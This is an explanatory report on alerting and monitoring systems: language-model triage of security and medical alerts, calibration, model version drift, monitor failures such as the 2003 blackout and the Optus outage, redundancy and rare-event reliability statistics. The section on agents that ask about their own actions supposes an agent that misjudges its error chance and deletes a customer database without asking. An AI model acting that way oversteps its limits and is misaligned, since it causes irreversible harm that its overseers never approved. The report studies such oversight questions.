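Asking the model to review its own decisions made results worse in two designs. One corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones, and the other corrected 25 and spoiled 132. AIDA's separate review changed 31 proposed decisions, all correctly, but every change dismissed a false alarm, so the review caught no missed attacks. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, AIDA's first stage alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, 92.6%, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Better instructions for the investigation therefore seem to explain most of the improvement in detection.

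The last row of the table shows that the test proves little about language models in general. Two rules about web errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those rules would have beaten AIDA. But nobody would know that in advance, and web errors are often harmless elsewhere. AIDA also did well in a second scenario with rarer and more varied attacks, catching 19 of 20 with two false alarms. Still, the main test compares ways of organising an investigation, and doesn't show that a language model is better than a good rule.

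Models do better when someone else has gathered the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models security alerts together with the relevant network recording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96 of 100 alerts correctly, and GPT-4o-mini classified 75 correctly. Half of those alerts were real attacks, which makes the set much easier than a normal day's work. In a second set of 35 alerts, GPT-4o-mini got only 18 right, while calling every alert false would have gotten 30 right.

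Language models also score higher on medical triage when the cases are tidy descriptions. In Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six current models chose the right level of care for 89% of written cases, and 3.1% of their answers contained a dangerous error. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models on the records of 39,375 real patients in Thessaloniki. The best one agreed with the doctors' urgency level 61.7% of the time. Those models were older, though, and had to choose among five levels rather than three.

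### Confidence that is not a probability

The cost rule needs a calibrated probability, and a language model's stated confidence usually isn't calibrated. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Such figures are little help to a hospital that needs to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

A model also assigns an internal probability to each word it produces. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that these probabilities can be well calibrated when the stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so a supplier who claims good calibration should say which was measured. Even good calibration may not help an analyst decide which alert to open first. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every alert the same figure.

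Developers can correct a model's confidence figures by comparing its past confidence with past results. *ConfTriage* (2026) does this for lung nodules and passes uncertain cases to a specialised classifier. It also seems wise to apply the alert threshold in ordinary software rather than leave it to the model. When *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers, models' confidence stayed about as informative as before, but the models failed to use it to hold back doubtful answers.

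### The same case, a different verdict

Unlike a conventional classifier, a language model may give different scores to the same data. Cai and colleagues submitted each of their 50 cases three times, and the share that got the same triage level every time ranged from 78% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant. For three of the 25 emergencies, at least one of Claude's three answers did not send the patient to the emergency department.

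Some verdicts are more stable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had the same model judge each of 774 records of other agents' work eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the records. But the alerts people see can still vary a lot when average agreement is high. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) scanned the same software for flaws ten times, and 93.1% of the 8,115 candidates got the same verdict in every run. Most candidates were clearly harmless, so the disagreements fell on the few that mattered. Together, the runs reported flaws at 243 places, only 56 of which appeared in all ten. In *MARS* (2026), a study of malware classification, verdicts were less consistent for malicious files than for harmless ones in 17 of 18 comparisons.

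Repeating the investigation can make this variation useful. In the urology test, Claude answered each of the three difficult emergencies three times and gave only five wrong answers in total, so it can have been wrong every time on at most one of them. Alerting whenever any run called for emergency care would have caught at least two of the three. It would have added no false alarms, because Claude never sent a non-emergency case to the emergency department.

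Taking the most urgent of several answers looks bad if accuracy is the only measure. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each. Taking the most urgent of the ten answers lowered accuracy by six percentage points on average, and taking the least urgent raised it by four. Most errors were already on the cautious side, and accuracy counts an unnecessary visit the same as a missed emergency. Only two of the cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about misses.

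Making a language model's answers more consistent does not necessarily make them correct. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) used settings that remove most of the randomness. The answers became more reproducible, but the model still underrated urgent symptoms.

### When the supplier changes the model

Kopka and colleagues found no steady improvement from older versions to newer ones. The most accurate, o1-mini, got 74% right. The later o4-mini-high made 140 errors in 450 answers, of which 96 were too urgent and 44 not urgent enough. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made 217 errors, and all but one were too urgent. A clinic that switched from o4-mini-high to GPT-5.2 and kept the same instructions would have more than doubled its unnecessary referrals and nearly eliminated answers that were not urgent enough.

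A supplier's update can therefore have the same effect as a new alert threshold that nobody at the hospital or security centre chose. Organisations should stay on one model version where the supplier allows it, and test any new version on a standard set of old cases before accepting it. The software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) records the model's name and settings and a digital fingerprint of each prompt and response. This log lets staff establish what they sent and what the model returned, but it doesn't prevent the model's behaviour from changing.

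### Delay, cost and persuasive summaries

AIDA took an average of 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert. That delay hardly matters for an intrusion that takes weeks to investigate, but it is nearly as long as the 15 seconds some monitors wait before sounding an alarm that a sedated patient has stopped breathing. At that price, the Illinois centre's 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day would cost about $2,600 to $14,600. Using the model only for doubtful cases is much cheaper. The sepsis system in San Diego called its language model only about ten times a day.

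A different risk is that analysts may believe the model's summary when it is wrong. In the login case, the first explanation was specific and sounded expert, but it was wrong. An analyst who read only that explanation might well have accepted it, because explanations can make people more likely to accept both true and false alerts. Tsegai and colleagues did not test how analysts use AIDA's reports.

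A safer summary would separate what the model found from what it inferred. It would also list which searches returned nothing and which failed, because an analyst who sees no results can't otherwise tell which happened. AIDA keeps these apart in a log that later steps can add to but not overwrite.

### Misses that nobody sees

When a model only ranks alerts, an analyst may still find a badly ranked attack further down the list. But if the model can close alerts and wrongly closes one for a real attack, the operator never sees it and has no reason to suspect that anything was missed.

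The share of dismissals that are correct is a poor measure of how well a system catches attacks. The best of the five simple designs missed 40% of attack alerts, yet about 92% of its dismissals were correct, because most alerts were harmless.

Automatic dismissal can still be worthwhile if it gives people time to respond to the remaining alerts. The invented detector described earlier caught 95% of events, but operators responded to only half of its alerts, so together they caught 47.5%. Suppose a language model removes most of the false alarms and operators then respond to 90% of the remaining alerts. If the model keeps 97% of true alerts, as AIDA did, the whole system catches 83% of events. If it keeps only 60%, like the best simple design, the system catches 51%, barely more than before.

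The first precaution is to log every dismissal with its reasons and evidence, so that staff can reopen the case if something later goes wrong. Somebody also has to read a sample of the log before then. A purely random sample will contain few misses, so reviewers should add extra cases from the riskiest groups, such as dismissals that followed only empty searches. Across the five simple designs, about 18% of these were wrong, roughly twice the share among other dismissals. Reviewers should also check cases where repeated runs disagree. They should see the raw alert before the model's explanation, or they may repeat the model's mistake.

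Some classes of event should always reach a person. San Diego's rule, for example, triggers an alert for any score above 0.75, whatever the language model finds. AIDA had no such rule and missed one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining administrator rights, a more serious event than the website scans that made up most of the test. Those two alerts apparently came from a group of 14 rarely triggered rules that produced only 18 alerts in the whole sample. Sending all 18 to an analyst would have meant at most 16 unnecessary checks.

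Unfamiliar cases need a similar route. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) report that COMPOSER labels a patient "indeterminate" when it withholds an alert about an unfamiliar case. The label protects the patient only if someone looks at it. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) propose five levels of autonomy based on a task's complexity and risk. This is a sensible way to decide which cases a model may close without a person, though they illustrate it only in a simulated security centre.

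### Agents that ask about their own actions

An agent that books travel or edits a database also has to decide when to alert a person, but the event it is judging is its own next action. Spielberg and Azaria (2021) gave an early account of this problem in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*. They score each action's potential harm from 0 to 1, and the agent asks permission for any action that scores above a threshold. To set the threshold, people label which sample actions need permission, and the designer picks the highest value that still catches, say, 95% of the actions that need it.

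The score is deliberately crude. Adding detergent to the laundry may score as high as adding it to a salad, because a simple model detects only that detergent is dangerous. Spielberg and Azaria accept such false alarms because a simple model needs less understanding of human values. They did not build such a model, and their method sets a fixed sensitivity without limiting how often the agent interrupts. If a household robot asked about every load of washing, its owner would soon start approving every request.

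When deciding whether to ask, an agent should consider how likely it is to be wrong as well as how much harm an error would do. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a rule that the agent should ask when its chance of error is greater than the burden of asking divided by the harm of an error. If an error is four times as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever it is more than 25% likely to be wrong.

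One study tested eight models on decisions such as whether a loan application would succeed, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini asked for help half the time when accuracy was about 53%, while four other models still asked that often when accuracy was above 90%. Without that information, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking for help 64.7% of the time, which rose to 87.1% when it was told how serious an error would be and allowed to reason for longer.

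In real work, nobody tells the agent how likely it is to be wrong. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask for them, but first had to notice that they were missing. With all the facts supplied, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing facts, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and at most 9% of the programming tasks.

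An agent must find every gap in a task to pass the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, found 61% of the gaps. A typical task has four, so if the model found each one independently, it would find them all in only 14% of single attempts. Only 54% of its questions addressed a real gap. Another language model played the human, so the test doesn't measure how real colleagues would react to the interruptions. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding well-aimed questions, and it learned to ask better ones and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

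AI developers also use separate monitors to flag their own agents' actions to staff, which makes oversight less dependent on an agent's willingness to ask. A fixed list of actions that always need permission serves the same purpose. Suppose asking a question counts as a loss of 1 unit and wrongly deleting a customer database counts as a loss of 1,000. An agent with a 1% chance of being wrong should ask, because the expected loss from deleting the database is 10 units. If it wrongly believes the chance is 0.05%, it will calculate an expected loss of half a unit and delete the database without asking.

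## How can an alerting system's own failure be noticed and survived?

When an alerting system is silent, either nothing important is happening or the system has stopped working, and the operator usually can't tell which.

An operator should be more suspicious of silence from a system that normally alerts often. Suppose a system is broken on 1% of days. If it normally sends at least one alert on nine days out of ten, a day without any raises the chance that it is broken to about 9%, which is worth a call to the IT desk. If it normally alerts once a month, the chance after a silent day is still about 1%. A system that monitors for very rare events could therefore be broken for weeks before anyone noticed, unless its designers provide some other sign that it is working.

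### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 55 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* calls it the largest outage in North American history. The outage began on the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its operators relied on software that sounded an alarm when a line switched off or a measurement crossed a limit.

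The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how FirstEnergy's alarm software failed. The last valid alarm came at 14:14. The program then stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid measurements, so the operators could have monitored the grid by going through their screens one at a time, but they didn't know they needed to. FirstEnergy could have set up an alarm for the failure of the alarm software, but had not.

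At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. The system automatically moved the stalled program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures paged the IT staff, who finished restarting the first server at 15:08. The startup checks showed every program running, so the IT staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. The investigators found no sign that the IT staff had told the control room about the failures or the restart. An operator first told the IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm.

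By then FirstEnergy had lost three major lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, each because it touched an overgrown tree. The operators had several clues. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a line that had briefly switched off. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Once both servers were down, charts in the control room drew flat lines at the last valid measurement, and there is no indication that anyone noticed. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds.

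MISO, the regional body that oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid, was also working without its usual tools. Its analyst had turned off the automatic runs of a grid model while correcting an error and gone to lunch without turning them back on. Someone discovered this at about 14:40, but the model then failed because it lacked the status of another line. It was not fully working again until 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

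With working alarms, the operators would have learned of the first lost line 36 minutes before the third one failed. The Task Force's modelling indicates that cutting off enough customers around Cleveland and Akron in that time would have saved the next major line. Still, the operators would have had to recognise the danger and accept a deliberate local power cut, and FirstEnergy did not routinely study what would happen if another line failed. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability council, does not accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, and traces the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations. That also applies to the alarm software, which had failed before. FirstEnergy had decided well before August to replace the whole control system.

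### The main ways a monitor fails

FirstEnergy's program stalled, but an alerting agent can also stop working while its own software runs perfectly.

| Failure | What the operator sees | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops | No alerts | A heartbeat signal |
| Data stop arriving | No alerts, or scores based on old readings | A check on the age of each input |
| An input freezes at its last value | A steady, normal reading | A check that the values still vary |
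| Conditions change, such as a new laboratory method | Plausible scores that are wrong | Comparison of inputs and alert rates with earlier months |
| More data arrive than the system can process | Late alerts, or none | An alarm on the length of the queue, and a separate queue for urgent messages |
| A message doesn't reach its recipient | No alerts | Test events sent through the whole chain |
| A supplier's service goes down | No alerts, often at many sites at once | A separate delivery path |
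| Someone tampers with a sensor or blocks its signal | Missing or falsely normal data | An alert whenever the signal is lost, and a second sensor of another kind |

No safeguard in the table covers every failure, so an organisation also needs a simple backup rule that runs separately from the main model, and a way for staff to do the work by hand.

### Heartbeats and fresh data

A heartbeat is a short message that the monitor sends at regular intervals to a separate program, which alerts someone if the messages stop. Suppose the monitor sends one every minute and the network loses 1% of them at random. If a single missing message triggers an alert, staff will get about 14 false alerts a day and soon stop believing them. If the alert requires three missing messages in a row, a false one will occur about once every two years, and staff will still learn of a real failure within about four minutes.

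The program that receives the heartbeat should run on different equipment from the monitor, since a power cut could otherwise stop both. It should alert both the operators and the IT staff when the heartbeat stops. FirstEnergy's servers sent pages when they failed, but only to people who weren't watching the grid.

A monitor can keep sending heartbeats even when it is useless. At 15:08 every program on FirstEnergy's restarted server was running, so a simple "still here" message would probably have been falsely reassuring. A better message would include proof of recent work, such as the number of patients scored in the past hour and the age of the oldest reading used. If the monitor scored only 40 of a ward's 78 patients, the other 38 may have no protection even though alerts are still arriving.

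Each input needs its own age limit, because yesterday's blood test may still be usable when yesterday's oxygen reading is not. When an input is too old, the system should show "no current score" instead of the last score, because a green icon based on yesterday's readings encourages staff to assume the patient is fine. Frozen inputs, which keep repeating an old value, are harder to detect because they can arrive with a new timestamp. Real measurements vary a little, so a heart rate that stays at exactly 72 for an hour is more likely to come from a stuck feed than from the patient.

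### Sending a test event through the whole chain

The most direct check is to give the system an event it should detect. A hospital could create a fictitious patient with dangerously abnormal vital signs and confirm that the page reaches a phone. FirstEnergy's frozen program would have failed such a test. With a test every ten minutes, the operators could have known by about 14:30 that they had no alarms, more than half an hour before the first major line failed.

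The interval between tests limits how long a failure can stay hidden. If a monitor breaks once a year at a random time and only a test can reveal the fault, monthly tests leave it broken for an average of 15 days. It then misses about 4% of the year's events, in addition to those it would miss when working. With daily tests, the figure falls to about 0.1%. Software can receive most of these tests and a person can acknowledge perhaps one per shift, so that the tests don't add to alert fatigue.

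A test also has to follow the same route as a real event. In September 2025, engineers upgrading firewalls for the Australian phone company Optus took one out of service without diverting its traffic, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's commentary on the independent review. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not calls to 000, the emergency number. According to a draft Optus statement released by Australia's Department of Infrastructure, the initial tests showed normal calls connecting, and national call volumes raised no concern.

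The outage lasted about 14 hours and affected three states and territories and part of a fourth. The news agency AAP reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed, and that an Optus call centre did not pass on early warnings from five people who couldn't get through. With three quarters of calls failing, the chance that four test calls to 000 from the affected regions would all connect was less than 1%.

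Optus and its contractor, Nokia, each received an alert during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed that the upgrade had caused a false alarm. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the alert was related to the upgrade, and nobody investigated further. The review calls this astounding, since the upgrade might have caused a real problem. Surfing Complexity objects that such signals are often ambiguous, and that the review did not examine why the engineers' interpretation made sense to them. The objection is fair, and it strengthens the case for an automatic test call after every change, because a failed call is much harder to dismiss as a false alarm.

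Test calls to emergency services take up call-takers' time. Surfing Complexity points out that Australian rules require carriers to minimise non-genuine calls to 000, while the review calls for customers to test their own phones. Having a machine answer labelled test calls would avoid this burden on call-takers. DITRDCSA, the department responsible for communications, told parliament it expected a code requiring the three mobile networks to run end-to-end tests every six months. Those tests would be a useful check on equipment, but they could not replace a test after each upgrade.

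An alert can also fail at delivery without the sender knowing. During the Hawk Fire near Reno, Nevada, in August 2026, Washoe County's emergency manager thought her warnings were going out on radio and television, but they never aired. KUNR's *Hawk Fire alert failure illustrates flaws in national system* (2026) reports that the county found out in early September, when a local radio station checked its broadcast log and asked about it. The supplier of the county's alerting software said its records appeared to show that staff had not selected the broadcast option, but the manager says they did.

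Whoever is right, the county had no confirmation that its warnings had aired. A radio receiver in its office, with software to check that each one aired within a few minutes, would have exposed the failure while the fire was still burning.

The United States tests its broadcast alert system nationally, and the law requires a test every three years, according to CNN's *This is only a test*. For the test scheduled for 17 November 2026, broadcasters must file results within 48 hours and detailed data within 45 days, according to the Massachusetts Broadcasters Association's *FCC announces nationwide EAS test Nov. 17* (2026). These reports make the test far more useful than sending a message without checking whether anyone received it. But the federal government issues the test message, so the test would not reveal a fault in the software a county uses to send its own warnings.

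### When the alerting service goes down

Many organisations pay another company to deliver their alerts. PagerDuty, for example, calls engineers when its customers' computer systems fail. PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025) describes how the company's own service failed. A programming error made a new feature open a separate connection to the internal message system for every request, instead of reusing one. At its peak, this added almost 4.2 million connections an hour, and the message system ran out of memory.

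For 38 minutes, PagerDuty rejected about 95% of the events that customers' systems sent through its main interface. Over a longer period, about 23% of notifications were at least five minutes late. The company's public status page also failed to update for the first two hours, because its automatic updates depended on the system that had broken. Customers who checked the page during that time would have seen no sign of an outage.

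PagerDuty's own engineers had trouble finding the fault. Of the 19 most urgent pages they received during the incident, 18 concerned a less important function and hid the errors in the core service. The team responsible for the new feature didn't know the feature was the cause. After the service recovered, they extended it from 25% to 75% of traffic, which caused a second outage the same day.

A customer could have limited the harm with a second delivery path. PagerDuty's servers returned an error code for each event they rejected, so the customer's software could have sent a text message through another supplier when it received one. Late notifications are harder to handle because the service has accepted the event and the sender receives no error. The sender therefore needs to use the second path whenever no person has acknowledged the alert within a set time.

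The second path has to be separate in practice. Two phone apps that use the same hospital wireless network will fail together, and so may two suppliers that rent computers from the same data centre. A pager or a landline to the switchboard is a better backup for either app, even if it carries less information.

The US National Weather Service had a separate way to send warnings when its systems failed on 11 August 2026, as severe storms crossed the Ohio Valley. Freedman reports in *A software glitch prevented weather warnings from going out* that from 6:00 to 7:14 p.m. Eastern time, warnings were late on phones, weather apps and television, in some cases by 20 minutes or more. The average tornado warning comes 13 minutes before the tornado, so a 20-minute delay could use up all of the notice. Warnings still reached NOAA Weather Radio on time, but this helped only people with a receiver turned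 on.

An unnamed source told Freedman that a software upgrade had caused the outage, while the agency's spokesman confirmed only an internal software issue. Because of the flood risk, NOAA had told staff that morning, in *Enhanced Caution Has Been Declared* (2026), to pause changes to operational systems for 24 hours unless a manager approved them. If the source is right, either a manager approved the upgrade or someone went ahead without approval. This is a good rule for any alerting system, since failures often happen during maintenance, which can usually wait for a quiet day.

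A second channel can also reveal that the first has failed. One week later, a man driving home through West Allis, Wisconsin, got a tornado warning on his phone and noticed he couldn't hear the usual siren. The county later confirmed an equipment failure, according to TMJ4's *West Allis resident raises concerns after tornado sirens fail during severe weather* (2026). An organisation with two channels could automatically check that every alert sent on one also appeared on the other.

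### Two monitors and a shared blind spot

A second monitor protects against the failure of the first and also changes how many events the system misses while both are working. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of events and raises a false alarm on 5% of non-events, and their errors are independent.

If two monitors err independently, each missing 10% of events and having a 5% false alarm rate, a system that alerts when either fires misses only 1% of events (0.10 × 0.10), but its false alarm rate is 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If the system requires both monitors to fire, the false alarm rate drops to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), but it misses 19% of events (1 − 0.90 × 0.90).

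Two monitors rarely make independent errors. Suppose each misses 10% of events, and half of those misses come from a shared blind spot, a type of event that neither can detect. These events make up 5% of the total. Each monitor also misses 5 in 95 of the remaining events, or about 5.3%, and if those misses are independent, both monitors miss about 0.28% of the remaining events. A system that alerts when either monitor fires therefore misses 5% + 0.95 × 0.28%, or about 5.3% of all events, roughly five times the 1% it would miss if all errors were independent. Adding a third monitor with the same blind spot would barely help, because the miss rate could never fall below 5%.

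The table applies these rates to 10,000 cases with 100 events. As in the earlier example, each miss counts as much as 50 false alarms.

| Arrangement | Events missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10 | 495 | 995 |
| Either fires, independent errors | 1 | 965 | 1,015 |
| Both must fire, independent errors | 19 | 25 | 975 |
| Either fires, shared blind spot | 5.3 | 965 | 1,228 |
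| Both must fire, shared blind spot | 14.7 | 25 | 762 |

At these costs, a second monitor that can raise alerts by itself isn't quite worth having even when its errors are independent, because it catches nine more events but adds 470 false alarms. If the two monitors share a blind spot, the second catches fewer than five more events for the same number of added false alarms. Requiring both monitors to agree looks better in every comparison, but only while both are working. If one stops, the system can't alert at all and misses all 100 events, so it must switch to the surviving monitor alone as soon as a heartbeat stops.

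The Optus outage shows how a second observer can miss the same failure as the first. Telstra, another phone company, runs the service that answers 000 calls, but it learned of the outage from Optus's televised press conference. It told a parliamentary inquiry that its systems had operated normally and that it had found no evidence of failed calls, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Calls that never left Optus's network could not appear in Telstra's records as failures. The missing calls might have shown up as an unusual drop from one region, but only if someone had been comparing regional numbers with what was normal for that time of day.

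Monitors that use different data are less likely to miss the same event than monitors that run different models on the same data. If a nurse hasn't yet entered a patient's breathing rate, a decision-tree model and a language model reading the same record will both miss the change. A bedside sensor with one fixed limit might catch it. A simple rule can also be a good backup, since the rule-based NEWS score outperformed a proprietary AI score in Edelson's comparison of early warning systems.

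An organisation can estimate the overlap from past events. Suppose two monitors each missed 20 of 200 events. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to have missed about two of the same events, while 10 or 11 would suggest a shared blind spot of the size assumed above. This estimate is probably too low, because events that both monitors missed are the most likely to be absent from the records.

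### Whether staff can still do the work by hand

People who rely on an alerting system check for trouble less often themselves. They can also lose the skill to find it when they do check.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software but still did some examinations without it. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after.

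A drop of six percentage points among experienced doctors is worrying, but the study can't establish that they had lost skill. The patients before and after were different, and they weren't randomly assigned to be examined with or without the software. Three months also seems a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to the software's help, in which case a reminder might restore their performance faster than retraining. Whichever explanation is right, the immediate effect on patients is the same when a hospital's software fails.

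Organisations can get out of practice too. PagerDuty had prepared scripts for recovering data and a manual method for updating its status page. After the outage, it found that it had not tested some of the scripts recently, and it concluded that staff should rehearse the backup procedures more often. It now plans monthly drills, including some for a failure of its own paging service.

A hospital could run a similar drill by hiding the alerts from a ward for one shift while the software keeps running. A nurse outside the ward would watch the hidden alerts and step in if a patient was in danger. Afterwards, staff could compare the patients they had identified with those the software had flagged. Repeating the drill every few months would show whether staff were getting worse at identifying these patients without alerts, which a written procedure can't do.

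### A safe degraded mode

A degraded mode is a reduced way of working that staff adopt when part of the system fails. It should begin with an unmistakable notice on every screen where alerts or scores normally appear, such as "No alerts since 14:14. Check patients by hand." One named person on each shift should have the authority to declare the degraded mode without first proving what has gone wrong. FirstEnergy's IT staff knew that their servers had failed long before they knew how this had affected the alarms, and telling the control room at 14:41 would have been enough for it to declare a degraded mode.

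Staff then need a task they can complete. On a 78-bed ward, an extra five-minute check of every patient every four hours would take 39 hours of nursing time a day. Checking the 15 patients with the highest recent risk every four hours and the other 63 every 12 hours would take 18 hours. That still requires more than two extra eight-hour nursing shifts a day, so the hospital has to decide in advance where the nurses will come from. If it can't find them, it could stop sending new high-risk patients to the ward until the alerts return. The equivalent in an industrial plant is to slow or stop the process.

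The plan should also specify when to attempt a repair. At FirstEnergy, the only fix was a complete restart of the control system. After 15:42 the IT staff and operators discussed a restart but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and they would have lost their remaining tools until the restart finished. If they had known about the fault at 14:14, they could have considered a restart before any of the three lines failed.

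After the software restarts, staff should continue their manual checks until a test event has passed through the whole chain and an operator has confirmed receiving it. Someone also has to find out what happened during the gap, because the system may never send the alerts it missed. *Notifications to Pagerduty, VictorOps, Slack, Webhook, Microsoft Teams and OpsGenie*, a notice from the computer-monitoring company Datadog, describes a fault that delayed customers' alerts for almost an hour. Datadog later sent most of the delayed messages, but not the queued pages to PagerDuty, because it judged that nobody could still act on them. That spares engineers a burst of outdated pages, but a problem that began during the gap may still be going on. On a hospital ward, it is safer to recalculate every patient's risk from current readings and send a new alert for anyone still above the threshold.

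## How can reliability be shown when the events are rare?

A successful test event shows that an alerting system is running, but not what share of real events it catches. Measuring that share can take decades if real events are rare.

### What a record without misses proves

If a system catches all ten events in its first year, that is weak evidence that it is reliable. A system that misses one event in five on average would also catch ten in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

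If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. For more than about 30 events, this rate is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that puts 100 low-risk heart patients in beds without heart monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. By the rule of three, the true risk could still be 3%.

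Showing a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 events without a miss. A site with ten events a year would need 30 years. If the system missed one event, the requirement would rise to about 474 events, or 47 years. Even a system with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of missing at least one event in 300.

Most alerting systems miss far more than 1% of events, but sensitivity is hard to measure at any level. If a system catches six of ten events, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 26% to 88%. With 60 of 100, it runs from 50% to 70%. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure, because a site with ten events a year may have thousands of non-events. Managers therefore learn how much trouble false alarms cause long before they learn how many events the system misses, and this may lead them to raise the alert threshold too far.

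A system can also catch every event by flagging every case, which makes its alerts useless. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction that needs surgery. On new patients, the model flagged all 136 obstructed kidneys, which by the rule of three suggests a miss rate below 2.2%. But it also flagged all 387 kidneys without an obstruction. The 136 results came from only 45 patients, and results from the same child are not independent. Counting patients instead raises the limit to about 7%.

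In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine a nuclear plant's protection system and conclude that treating tests as independent can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic.

Developers can also produce a perfect record by choosing the threshold after the test. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) do this openly for software that estimates the ages of shoppers buying age-restricted goods. They set the threshold so that the software flags every under-age person in the test, then report the share of adults it lets through without a manual check. In their simulation, this was 82% with 60 under-age people in the test, 71% with 600 and 77% with 1,500. A single unusual estimate made the result for 600 worse than the result for 1,500.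 The method shows how many adults must be checked manually to catch every under-age person in the test, but Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that it can overstate reliability. To support a claim about future misses, developers should fix the threshold before testing it on new events.

### Getting evidence sooner

A site with ten years of records can test a system immediately on about 100 past events. However, the records may include readings that staff entered hours late, and events that nobody recognised appear as non-events. Live data can also arrive in a different form. In the kidney study, the area under the ROC curve was 0.90 on past data but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients, mainly because the model had learned from JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the area to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 on a second group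 of new patients.

Kwong and colleagues found the fault by running the model silently on new patients, as the Toronto hospital did with CHARTwatch before launch. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that also ran the software silently, so its wrong output could not influence radiologists. Silent running is good for finding data faults and counting false alarms. It gives much weaker evidence about misses, because a six-month run at a site with ten events a year would include only about five. It also can't show how operators would respond.

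A supplier's claim to have completed a silent trial means little without details. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found no clear guidelines for such trials and great variation in how researchers run them. A buyer should ask how long the trial lasted, how many real events it included and whether the developers set a pass mark beforehand.

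Staged or simulated events can provide hundreds of tests in a week, but they show only how well the system detects the kinds of event that someone thought to stage. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the risk that a faulty procedure for generating tests never produces the inputs that make the software fail. Suppose a system catches all 300 staged events, but these resemble only 80% of real events, and the system misses half of the other 20%. It then misses 10% of real events, and another 300 tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal that. People who did not build the system should design some of the tests, using past misses and near misses where they can.

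Sites can pool their events, so thirty sites with ten events each per year could collect 300 in a year. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes a sepsis system evaluated on 98 septic patients, a number reached in three weeks by pooling data from five hospitals. The reported sensitivity was 91%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 95%, so even with 98 cases the miss rate is uncertain by a factor of about three. Pooling can also hide a bad site. If 29 sites miss nothing and one misses half of its ten events, the pooled miss rate is only 1.7%. Each site should therefore publish its own count of misses and events alongside the total, even though one site's count proves little.

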